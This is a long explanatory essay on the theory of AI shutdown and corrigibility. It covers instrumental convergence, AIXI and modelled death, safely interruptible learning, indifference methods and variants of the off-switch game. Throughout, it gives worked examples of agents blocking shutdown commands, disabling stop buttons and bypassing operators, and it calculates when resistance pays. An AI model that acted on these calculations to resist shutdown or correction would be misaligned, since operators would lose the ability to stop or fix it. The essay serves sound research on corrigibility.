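In his proof, an agent chooses between two situations. In the first, it can rule out one outcome and leave the rest equally likely. In the second, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. Suppose there are ten outcomes. An agent that is easy to please, with one outcome worth 0 and the rest worth 1, gets 1 in the first situation and about 0.92 on average in the second. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and the rest worth 0, averages about 0.11 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Neither situation is more powerful for both agents.

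Shutdown can present the same problem. Suppose the agent that looks after files can make any one of the three outcomes 90% likely, with a 5% chance of each of the others. If it shuts down, its replacement will certainly move the files.

- If two outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0, staying on is worth 0.95. Shutdown is worth 1 whenever moving the files is one of the two good outcomes, so two-thirds of such goals favour shutdown.
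- If one outcome is worth 1 and two are worth 0, staying on is worth 0.9. Shutdown is better only when moving the files is the one good outcome, so two-thirds of such goals favour staying on.

Tarsney expects better predictions for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to make almost any outcome almost certain. If agents could make any outcome 99% likely, the easy-to-please ones that favour shutdown would gain only 0.005 from shutting down, instead of 0.05. Almost any small advantage of staying on would then change their choice. With absolute power, they would gain nothing by shutting down.

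In a world with many powerful people and agents, seeking power is risky and closes off other options, so Tarsney thinks his results may be of little use in predicting what an agent will do there. The argument from random goals is therefore strongest for agents far more capable than anyone who might replace or oppose them.

### Agents with several goals

An agent's utility function can combine many goals. Thorstad says the argument should consider them all together and needs a rule for how the agent balances goals that conflict.

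The simplest rule adds the value of repairs to the value of respecting the operator's wishes, so the size of the job matters. The fault-repairing agent with ten faults gained 3.5 repairs by blocking the shutdown, so a penalty of five repairs for going against its operator's wishes was enough to make it comply. With *N* faults and the same even chance of shutdown, blocking gains (*N* − 3)/2 repairs. Under the same penalty, the agent blocks the shutdown once there are more than 13 faults, and with 100 faults it would gain 48.5 repairs by doing so. A fixed penalty can therefore work on small jobs and fail on large ones. To prevent this, the penalty would have to grow with the job, or respecting the operator's wishes would have to take priority over repairs altogether.

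Other goals can also make the agent more willing to stop. Thorstad points out that an existential catastrophe would greatly hinder many goals. An agent whose work was leading to one would have a reason to accept shutdown if it valued anything the catastrophe would destroy. An agent that cared only about the work, and could finish it despite the catastrophe, would have no such reason.

### What it means to promote a goal

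Bostrom's argument also assumes that we know when an act promotes a goal. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin examines this assumption in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. He argues against the claim that almost any goal gives a superintelligent agent a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources, but parts of his argument also apply to survival.

Doing nothing can promote a goal. Sharadin gives the example of a job applicant who will get the job only if he does nothing more about it. This is a counterexample to the natural view that promoting a goal means making success more likely than doing nothing would, since doing nothing can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Doing nothing also promotes the goal of an agent that will be shut down automatically and replaced by a successor that is better at its job.

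Sharadin prefers to compare acts directly, so that doing one thing rather than another promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. Eating people rather than poison promotes almost any goal, but that is no reason to fear someone unless they are likely to face that choice. Likewise, acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but agents will rarely have only those two options. A choice between extreme and moderate resources is more realistic, but for many goals extreme resources don't make success more likely. For example, a person with a million dollars is no more likely to succeed in buying a stick of gum than a person with one dollar.

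This objection is weaker against survival, because a shutdown request can create the kind of forced choice that Sharadin thinks is rare. But designers can add a third option. Sharadin suggests that a guaranteed basic income could keep agents from having to choose between extreme resources and none, and a good handover could give an agent facing shutdown a similar middle option. Suppose the fault-repairing agent can spend half of the first day writing notes that would let a successor complete 90% of the remaining work. If its goal is that somebody repairs the faults, writing the notes and not blocking the shutdown is worth 0.5 + ½ × 9 + ½ × 8.1 = 9.05, while blocking is worth 9, so the agent complies.

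Sharadin also considers the view that an act promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. If the goal is to count every grain of sand on a beach, counting one more grain promotes it. Blocking a shutdown counts no grains, so on this view it doesn't promote the goal. But buying paint wouldn't promote the goal of painting a wall either, which suggests that promoting a goal involves more than matching. Sharadin notes that supporters of this view usually accept that an act can also promote a goal by making success more likely, and then the comparison between complying and resisting matters again.

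### Whether an agent has to keep its goals

Self-preservation includes resisting modification. The usual explanation is that an agent would serve its present goal badly by letting someone replace it. The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler reject this explanation in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025). They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing those ends for good reasons). The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

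Suppose nine faults remain when operators offer to change the fault-repairing agent's goal to writing documentation. If it accepts, it will ignore the faults, but repairing them will no longer be its goal. On this view, accepting isn't irrational.

One reply is that the agent makes its mistake when it accepts, because at that moment it still has the goal of repairing the faults and must keep that goal to repair them. A defender of the timing problem could answer that a goal doesn't apply to a future in which the agent no longer has it.

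Whether this answer works depends on how the agent evaluates the future. If it scores later days with its present utility function, refusing is worth nine repairs and accepting is worth none, so it refuses. If it scores each day with the utility function it will have that day, it accepts as long as it expects documentation to score higher. An agent that is good at finding means could use either method. But the old argument assumes an agent that maximises one stable utility function, and that agent refuses. The bias Gallow describes towards keeping one's desires depends on a similar assumption, because his agent judges the change by its current desires. Tarsney assumes that his agents are certain their utilities will never change.

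The timing problem also seems to prove too much, because it would apply to shutdown as well. If a robot on its way to fetch coffee lets someone switch it off, it has no goals afterward, so it never fails at a goal it has at the time. But it had the goal when it chose to allow the shutdown, and that choice meant no coffee. Anyone who thinks this is a poor way to pursue coffee should think the same of a robot that lets someone delete its interest in coffee.

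## Agents whose world model leaves out their own shutdown

The coffee robot protects its off switch only if its world model connects the switch with the coffee. The fault-repairing agent stopped blocking the shutdown command once its model no longer included the off state. Designers might therefore be able to make an agent safe by limiting what it knows, but this depends on what they leave out, because an agent with no concept of being off can still act in ways that keep it on.

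### AIXI and the world it models

Much of the theory concerns AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. Each of AIXI's hypotheses about the world is a computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs its percepts (observations and rewards). AIXI considers every such program and gives a program of ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. After each percept, AIXI discards the programs that predicted something else, then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it as a model of perfect learning and planning.

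Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such an agent "dualistic" and compare it to someone playing a video game. The player sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. He never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't in the game. AIXI can't appear in its own hypotheses either, because they are all computable and AIXI is not. A real agent is embedded in its world, meaning it is made of the same stuff as its surroundings and is too small to model them completely.

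*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) points out that AIXI assumes nothing in its environment will overwrite its policy. It has no hypothesis in which operators edit its code and it chooses differently afterwards, but it does have hypotheses in which someone presses a red button and every later reward is zero. If its experience supported one of these button hypotheses, AIXI would keep people away from the button, even though it would not represent any link between the button and its own code.

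### Death as missing probability

AIXI also has an unintended way of representing its own end. Some programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so AIXI has to keep them among its hypotheses. The probabilities it gives to the possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1. For example, it might give one possible percept a probability of 60% and the only other one 30%, leaving 10% unassigned. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing 10% as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die, meaning that it will receive no more percepts and take no more actions.

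*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proves that AIXI behaves exactly as if the probability missing from its predictions belonged to a state with zero reward that it could never leave. An agent can therefore take death into account without explicitly representing it, so designers can't rely on deleting the off state to make an agent ignore shutdown. The fault-repairing agent complied because its altered model predicted that it would keep running. If the designers had deleted the off state without reassigning its probability, the agent would have blocked the command as before.

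*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example of how the missing probability affects a choice. At each step, an agent can take a safe act for a reward of 1 or a risky act for a reward of 2, but half the time the risky act ends the run before the reward arrives. The agent weights the reward at step *t* by 1/2ᵗ. Always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth ⅔, so the agent plays safe.

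If the designers subtract 3 from every reward, playing safe is worth −2 and taking the risk is worth −⅓, so the agent now takes the risk. Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for an agent that knows its environment. Such an agent avoids certain immediate death if its rewards are never negative and some action has a value above zero, and seeks it if its rewards are always negative. This is the zero-point problem again, but here the reward for being off is zero because missing probability adds nothing to the sum, not because a designer chose it.

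Martin and colleagues suggest using this as a "tripwire". An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to find out how, before it became dangerous. They admit that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk. I think a more basic problem is that switching oneself off is usually much easier than doing useful work, so the agent would probably destroy itself long before it could do any.

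Wyeth and Hutter also question whether missing probability has anything to do with death. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of dying. It may only mean that some of the agent's hypotheses have stopped making predictions and that the agent doesn't know what comes next. The agent can handle this ignorance by assuming the worst continuation that the rewards allow. When zero is the lowest possible reward, that means zero reward forever, so the agent behaves as it would if it expected to die.

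In the example with rewards of 1 and 2, the worst continuation is a reward of 1 at every step. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3 and playing safe is worth 1, so the agent takes the risk. Subtracting 3 from every reward no longer changes the choice, because taking the risk is then worth −5/3 and playing safe −2. The agent's apparent attitude to death therefore depends on how its designers fill a gap in its predictions. Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

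### What survival teaches an agent

An agent can learn from experience that an act is harmless but not that it is fatal, because it observes nothing after it dies. Suppose the true chance of death is 10% at every step, and the agent starts out 99% sure of this. Its only other hypothesis is a safe world with the same percepts, in which it never dies. After surviving 50 steps, it gives the safe world a probability of 66%, and after 100 steps 99.7%. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of death also tends to zero as it keeps surviving, however high the true risk is.

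This holds only for risks that the agent takes. In another of the paper's examples, one act is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never gets evidence that jumping is safe. In the paper's words, it learns "that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal".

In an earlier calculation, surviving made an agent less willing to comply with shutdown, because it came to expect fewer hardware failures and so a longer future. Surviving has the opposite effect if the agent is learning how likely the operators are to use the shutdown command. An agent that leaves the command alone and keeps running will come to think that the command is rarely used, which gives it less reason to interfere. But an agent that blocks the command every time learns nothing from its survival about what the operators would have done.

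### Putting the agent's code into its world

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied an AIXI-like agent that knows its environment can read and rewrite its code. They also gave the agent a "delusion box", which lets it alter its percepts before they arrive. An agent that maximises reward uses the box to give itself the highest reward at every step.

In the case Ring and Orseau analyse most closely, the environment can either leave the agent's code alone or replace it with a simple program that no longer uses the box to produce reward. The agent then gets full reward exactly when its code is intact, which makes it equivalent to a "survival agent", whose only goal is to keep its original code. Ring and Orseau argue this for an agent that knows its environment, and they expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way.

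An agent that understands it has code doesn't necessarily become concerned only with survival. The paper also describes a knowledge-seeking agent, which has no use for the delusion box because it can't learn about the world from percepts it has made up. This agent still tries to survive so that it can go on learning, but keeping its code intact is not enough to satisfy it. The reward-maximising agent cares only about survival because the box already gives it everything else it wants.

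Theorists have since worked on universal agents that model themselves. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) constructs one using a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that lets an agent reason about programs as powerful as itself. AIXI therefore cannot model its own code because of how Hutter defined it, and a very capable agent need not have the same limitation.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

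Some designers want an agent's world model to leave out its own shutdown. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) begins with a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse or 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a human has to switch the robot off and bring it in. This lowers the average reward for carrying a box to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers want the boxes from outside more.

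Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy instead of an event in its world. When an operator presses the button, the agent follows an "interruption policy", such as stopping all movement. They call an agent safely interruptible if it still learns to do what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Some learning algorithms already do this. Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate the value of each act in each state, and both update the estimate after every step. They differ in what they add to the reward *r* they have just received:

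- Q-learning uses *r* + γ × the value of the best act in the next state.
- Sarsa uses *r* + γ × the value of the act the agent actually takes next.

If an operator forces an agent to take a bad action, Sarsa includes that action in its value estimates, but Q-learning doesn't. Suppose an agent can earn 0.9 per step in one room, or 1 per step by moving to a second room and working there. In the second room, operators interrupt it half the time, which sends it back to the first room with no reward for that step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, staying in the first room is worth 1.8. Q-learning values moving to the second room at 2, as if there were no interruptions, so the agent goes there. Sarsa values the move at only 1.6, so the agent stays in the first room, where nobody interrupts it.

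Sarsa needs only a small change to become safely interruptible, which is to update with an act drawn from the agent's own uninterrupted policy. According to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, an agent trained with Sarsa ignores an off switch if the algorithm records the act the agent chose, but tries to disable the switch if the algorithm records the act the agent was made to take. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) extends the analysis to other algorithms and other ways of changing an agent's acts.

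Orseau and Armstrong also prove that an idealised agent that learns to act well in every computable deterministic world can be safely interruptible. They offer this as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. The proof does refute the claim that intelligence alone produces resistance, but its scope is narrower than it seems.

In the proof, the agent can ignore some presses of the button, so that interruptions don't stop it from exploring. With the schedule Orseau and Armstrong use, a press works about 86% of the time after a thousand steps and 93% after a million. The guarantee covers what the agent learns in the long run, over repeated interruptions, so it doesn't apply to an agent that its operators switch off for good. Orseau and Armstrong don't know whether all algorithms can be made safely interruptible, and they name methods that adjust a whole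 policy directly as a doubtful case. The usual methods for training language models with rewards are of this kind.

### Planning as if shutdown cannot happen

Designers can also make an agent act as if it disbelieved in some event. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with a coin in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017). An agent that is certain of tails will bet on tails at any odds. An agent that expects a fair coin but gets the same fixed reward whenever it lands heads will do the same, because its bet affects its reward only when the coin lands tails. They prove that the two designs always lead to the same behaviour, as long as the agent can't influence the event.

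An agent can often influence its own shutdown, and the two designs then lead to different behavior. If the fault-repairing agent believes the shutdown won't happen, it works, just as it did when its model had no off state. Suppose instead that it believes in the shutdown but gets a fixed total reward of *c* if it happens. Working is then worth 5 + *c*/2, and blocking the command is still worth 9, so the agent blocks if *c* is below 8. If the agent can also trigger the command itself, it does so when *c* is above 10 and works only when *c* is between 8 and 10.

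One way to keep shutdown out of an agent's world model is to deceive the agent. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes a simulated robot that earns reward by staying on a blue cell. When operators used an ordinary stop button during training, the robot learned to walk to the button, disable it and return, earning a total reward of 9,945, slightly below the maximum. In the proposed design, pressing the button also moves the agent into a virtual world. The robot's body leaves the blue cell, but the robot still perceives itself there, earning reward, so it never learns that the button is worth disabling.

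*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) presents a stop button that doesn't require deceiving the agent. The agent builds a second world model that is designed to differ from the real world, works out the best action in that model, and then takes that action in reality. The agent could therefore know all about its shutdown without using that knowledge to choose its actions.

### Whether a capable agent can stay ignorant

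An agent that doesn't know about shutdown only because it has never encountered the idea will probably learn about it eventually. An agent that looks after servers must predict when machines will be off, what happens to the programs running on them, and how operators respond to errors. It would need a special exception to avoid applying this knowledge to the machine it runs on. The fault-repairing agent learned about its shutdown from an ordinary log that it had to read to do its job.

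Designers could leave shutdown out of an agent's world model by fixing its probability at zero, but the agent would then have to explain the evidence in some other way. Suppose operators pause it overnight, and it notices that its clock has jumped forward by eight hours. If it thought beforehand that a clock fault had a chance of 1 in 10,000 and tampering by an outsider 1 in 1,000,000, and it has no other explanation, it is now 99% sure that the clock is faulty and may try to repair a clock that works. The more often operators pause the agent, the more false beliefs of this kind it needs. Deceiving the agent with a virtual world has the same problem, because a more capable agent needs a more convincing one.

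Designs like Q-learning and Holtman's are more promising because they leave the agent's knowledge intact and change only how it plans or learns. However, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function. An agent that plans as if its policy will never change doesn't anticipate those consequences, so although it won't resist its operators' corrections, it also has no reason to avoid damaging its own code by accident.

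Designers also need good behaviour in tests to carry over to real use. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) studied whether agents that shut down in one environment would still do so in a slightly different one. Suppose every policy within some distance of optimal takes fewer than *N* steps on average to shut down. They prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, policies within half that distance take fewer than *N* + 1, as long as they don't "play dead" by entering a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but that the agent can leave again. Where such a state exists, even a tiny change in the environment can produce an agent that never shuts down. For language models, they prove a limit on how fast the chance of shutdown can fall as the inputs change. Neither result gives much assurance about an agent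 that complied only because it didn't know about the off switch, since learning about it may not be a small change.

### Work left in a dangerous state

An agent that doesn't expect to stop also doesn't prepare for it. Orseau and Armstrong recognise this problem for scheduled interruptions, such as one at 2 a.m. every night. The agent should then accept the interruption and also leave its work in good order beforehand, which they say "may require a completely different solution". Gunter and colleagues cite a stricter standard for shutdown, from Carey and Everitt, which requires among other things that shutting the agent down is never harmful.

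Suppose an agent can reorganise a hospital's records in two ways. The fast way is worth 10 if the agent finishes, but it makes the records unreadable until then, so stopping halfway is worth -10. The careful way is worth 8 if the agent finishes and 4 if it stops halfway. There is an even chance that operators will shut the agent down halfway through.

- An agent that ignores shutdown compares 10 with 8 and chooses the fast way, which is really worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0.
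- An agent that expects shutdown and can't prevent it chooses the careful way, which is worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 4 = 6.
- An agent that expects shutdown and can block it at a loss of 1 does so and then works the fast way, for a total of 9.

Knowing that it may be shut down makes the agent careful, but also gives it a motive to resist. Designers might keep the agent careful without giving it this motive by making its planning model wrong in only one respect. The model gives shutdown its true probability of one half, but treats that probability as something the agent can't change. Blocking the command then appears to lose the agent 1 for no gain, so it leaves the command alone and chooses the careful way.

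An agent whose world model leaves out its own shutdown would do nothing to keep the shutdown command working. If it needed the disk space the shutdown program was using, it would delete the program, because in its world model the deletion would not change the chance of shutdown.

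## Uncertainty about the objective as a reason to accept shutdown

An agent has a reason to keep its shutdown command working if it thinks its operators may use the command to stop mistakes that it can't recognise itself. An agent that is unsure of its own objective may well think this. Uncertainty about the future often makes staying on more valuable, because a running agent can learn more and choose later, but uncertainty about the objective can make it less valuable, because the operators may already know what the agent would have to find out.

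### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as a game between a human and a robot. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility but doesn't know exactly what that utility is. It moves first and has three choices:

- Act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the off switch.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Propose the act and wait. The human, who knows what the act is worth, then either lets the robot go ahead or switches it off.

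Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting for a human who always decides correctly has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the act if it is good and stops it if it is bad. The robot therefore leaves the off switch alone, even though the act is probably good.

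Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, waiting is never worse than the other two choices, whatever the robot believes, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. They compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative value, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether the act is good.

The result depends on this link between the press and the value of the act. If a faulty switch turned the robot off half the time at random, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

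### Operators who make mistakes

If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

Suppose a robot is considering an act that has a 60% chance of gaining 10 and a 40% chance of losing 10, so acting is worth 2 on average. The robot can instead wait for a human to allow the act or switch the robot off. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e* on average, which is more than 2 as long as *e* is below 0.4. In general, when the possible gain and loss are the same size and the act is probably good, the robot waits if the human's chance of error is lower than the chance that the act is bad. A robot that is certain the act is good waits only for a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool.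 The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In one version of the game, the human allows an act worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. At β = 5, the human errs about 12% of the time if the act is worth +10 or −10, but 45% of the time if it is worth +1 or −1. A robot that is 60% sure the act is good would let the human decide at the higher stakes but not at the lower ones.

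Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, separate two human mistakes, stopping a good act and allowing a bad one. The robot then needs only five numbers to decide: the chance that the act is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the human's reliability in each case. Waiting is better than acting if the losses the human prevents are larger than the gains the human blocks.

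Suppose a robot can act immediately or wait for an operator to allow or stop the act. A good act is worth 10, a bad act −10 and a stopped act 0. One operator allows every good act but stops only half of the bad ones, while another stops every bad act but also half of the good ones. If the robot is 60% sure that the act is good, acting immediately is worth 2, and waiting is worth 4 with the first operator and 3 with the second, so it waits for either. If it is 95% sure, acting immediately is worth 9, and waiting is worth 9.25 with the first operator and 4.75 with the second, so it bypasses only the second. An agent therefore has a reason to resist shutdown only if it thinks its operators sometimes stop good acts, because otherwise it gains nothing by bypassing them, however many bad acts they miss.

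In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that Wängberg and colleagues model an irrational human as trying to minimise their own utility. This is unrealistic, but it doesn't change the calculation when there are only two options, because the wrong option is then also the worst one.

In one model, a robot learns a human's utility from their stated preferences. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot provably stays under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty explicitly instead of relying on a single best guess. The way developers collect preferences can also make people look less rational than they are, because people who must choose between two answers they can't rank may choose differently the next time. A robot that learned from such choices would have less reason to defer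 to them.

### What learning does to deference

Now suppose the robot has learned enough to be 95% sure that the act is good. Acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so waiting is better only if the human errs less than 5% of the time. Even a human who never errs adds only 0.5, compared with 4 before. If asking uses human time worth more than 0.5, the robot stops asking.

An agent can quickly lose its reason to defer. Suppose it faces the same choice every day, the act has the same unknown value each time, and the operator errs 10% of the time. When the agent is 60% confident that the act is good, it asks the operator. After one approval it is 93% confident, so its 7% chance of being wrong is lower than the operator's error rate, and it stops asking. If the approval was a mistake, the agent will repeat a bad act every day. An agent that runs for a long time may therefore have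 little reason to defer for most of that time.

Designers could keep the agent less confident than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes it less useful. If the evidence supports 95% confidence and the designers hold the agent at 60%, it waits for the operator, who errs 10% of the time, and gets 8.5 on average instead of the 9 it would get by acting without waiting. They also find that the loss is larger when the agent has more actions to choose from.

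An agent can also give up more by accepting shutdown when it has a long run ahead. In the game, the robot loses only a single act. Suppose a shutdown also ends nine later tasks, each worth 6. If the agent thinks a press of the off switch means only that today's act is bad, it would rather drop that act and stay on, because shutting down would lose it the 54 from the later tasks. The operators can avoid this by having a separate way to reject a single act and using the off switch only when the rest of the run would do more harm than good. The agent can then infer from a press that staying on isn't worthwhile.

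### Whether deference survives the learning

Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an exchange between Russell, whose research centre at Berkeley developed the approach, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks it fails.

In the post's example, an agent considers three theories equally likely: that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch. This is strong evidence against the first theory. If the agent bets on one of the other two, it has an even chance of being right. Shutdown is better if the humans alone would achieve more than half of what the agent could by following the right theory. With 1,000 theories left, a bet would almost certainly fail,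 so shutdown would look even better.

But the agent could instead resist the shutdown, find out which theory is right, and then act on it. If finding out is easy, this is worth nearly the full amount, more than the humans would achieve. In that case, uncertainty gives the agent a reason to question people but not to let them switch it off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise this limit. In their game, the robot can learn about the objective only from the human's decision. They note that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn from those sources, and then decide. In the original example, waiting is worth 5 when the operator errs 10% of the time. If the robot could instead disable the switch and find out for certain what the act was worth, at a loss of 0.5, the net value would be 5.5.

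Russell replied that the agent would still let itself be switched off, for the reasons in the original paper. He described an agent that starts with weak assumptions about what people want and only gradually becomes more certain. Yudkowsky argued that this initial uncertainty doesn't help if the agent learns the wrong utility function, because "it's never the best course of action to let yourself be shut down", and that nobody needs to shut the agent down if it learns the right one.

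Russell's argument applies while the agent is still learning and its operators' decisions are its best source of information. Yudkowsky's argument applies once the agent can learn from other sources or has nothing left to learn. It also applies earlier if the agent expects to reach that point and can do more for its objective by staying on until then. The danger is that an agent that has confidently learned the wrong objective may resist shutdown exactly when its operators most need to stop it. An agent that has learned the true objective resists only when its operators are making a mistake.

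An agent that knows its objective may still have reasons to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the human may know facts about the world that the robot doesn't. *The Veto Variable* argues that an agent sees human override as purely a drawback only if it is certain of both its goal and its competence in pursuing it. A fault-repairing agent might know exactly which faults matter and still doubt its repairs. It would then have a reason to keep the shutdown command working as long as its operators could catch errors it couldn't. That reason will probably weaken as the agent becomes more capable.

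### When the agent's model of the objective is wrong

An agent can be uncertain about its objective and still have ruled out the truth. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single programming error can do this. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.)

In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky act that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which and can advise the robot. The robot's reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error, which makes it value the bad case at +54 instead of −50. A robot with the error prefers the risky act in both cases, so it takes that act whatever the human advises. The error and the bad case occur together in 5% of all runs, and the loss of 50 in those runs averages 2.5 per run overall. No outcome is worth more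 than 2, so the human can expect a net loss.

Giving the robot the option to shut down when told doesn't help, because the faulty robot treats the instruction as more evidence about which case it is in. Carey then supposes designers hard-code the robot to shut down on command. The human can tell it to take the safe act and shut it down if it disobeys, which gives 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

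This protection fails if the faulty robot can avoid the situation in which the command works. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve the problem, because a working robot would then shut down too. Designers could instead give the robot a reward exactly equal to what it would lose by shutting down, but then any small benefit from avoiding the command, such as another use for the shutdown button's hardware, would be enough to make the robot avoid it.

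Carey argues that a shutdown button is meant for cases where every other assurance has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the designers having specified the objective correctly. He would prefer it to depend on something smaller, such as one verified module. This is a serious objection to relying on uncertainty alone, because the agent's uncertainty covers only the possibilities its designers thought to include.

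Other designs put deference above the task so that it doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate utilities, in order of priority: deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. Nayebi proves guarantees that hold over many steps, even if the agent learns each utility with some error. Benavoli and colleagues also propose giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over other tasks. No amount of task reward can then outweigh deference, however long the run. A sign error in the deference component could still be disastrous, but deference should be easier to specify and check than everything that people value.

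### When the operator doesn't know what the agent knows

In the original off-switch game, the human knows exactly what the agent's proposed action is worth. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study a version where the human and the agent each have only part of the information. They assume that the human is rational and that the agent wants exactly what the human wants.

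In their example, an agent helps a human delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The average payoff is then 1. The agent can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code, which gives an average payoff of (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. So under the best policy, the agent sometimes acts without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational.

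Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer without loss to a human who knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Learning from people therefore reduces an agent's reason to defer, until it has all of their relevant information and their decision adds nothing.

Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the agent defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the agent always asks if the human can see only the first digit of the version number. If the human can see the whole number, the best policy is to run one of the two types of code without asking, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3. Better communication can also reduce deference. In some games, adding one message to those the agent can send changes its best policy from always asking to almost never asking. If it can tell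 the human everything it has observed, it can again always defer.

These agents bypass the human only when doing so serves the human better on average, so a human who understood the game would agree to the policy in advance. In practice, however, an operator who sees an agent bypass oversight can't easily tell whether it did so because that serves the human better or because it has the wrong objective.

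Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* whether agents still defer when several of them interact. An agent might not defer if it could lose its chance to act while waiting. Suppose that in the original example a rival takes the opportunity first with probability *q*, leaving the robot with 0. Waiting for a perfect judge is then worth 6 × (1 − *q*), so the robot waits only if *q* is below two-thirds. If the robot is 95% confident in the action, it waits only if *q* is below about 5%.

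### Signals the agent doesn't trust

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that uncertainty might not lead to deference, partly because an agent might not value learning about people's preferences. The theorem that an agent should never refuse free information assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer to avoid evidence because it could be misleading. An agent that isn't certain it will update correctly can also rationally refuse free information. Neth expects real agents to have such doubts, because exact updating is too hard to compute in general and physical systems can malfunction.

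The second reason applies even to an ideal learner. An assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for its user, Alice, and thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer always reflects her true preference, asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because there is a 90% chance that she wants the booking, and it is then worth 45 on average. Booking without asking is better if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer doesn't reflect her true preference, because the assistant mishears her or she is deceiving herself.

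This also shows that an agent can value information without valuing deference. If Alice's answers are wrong 2% of the time, doing what she says is worth about 39.7, while hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth 40 because the assistant would book the hotel whatever she said.

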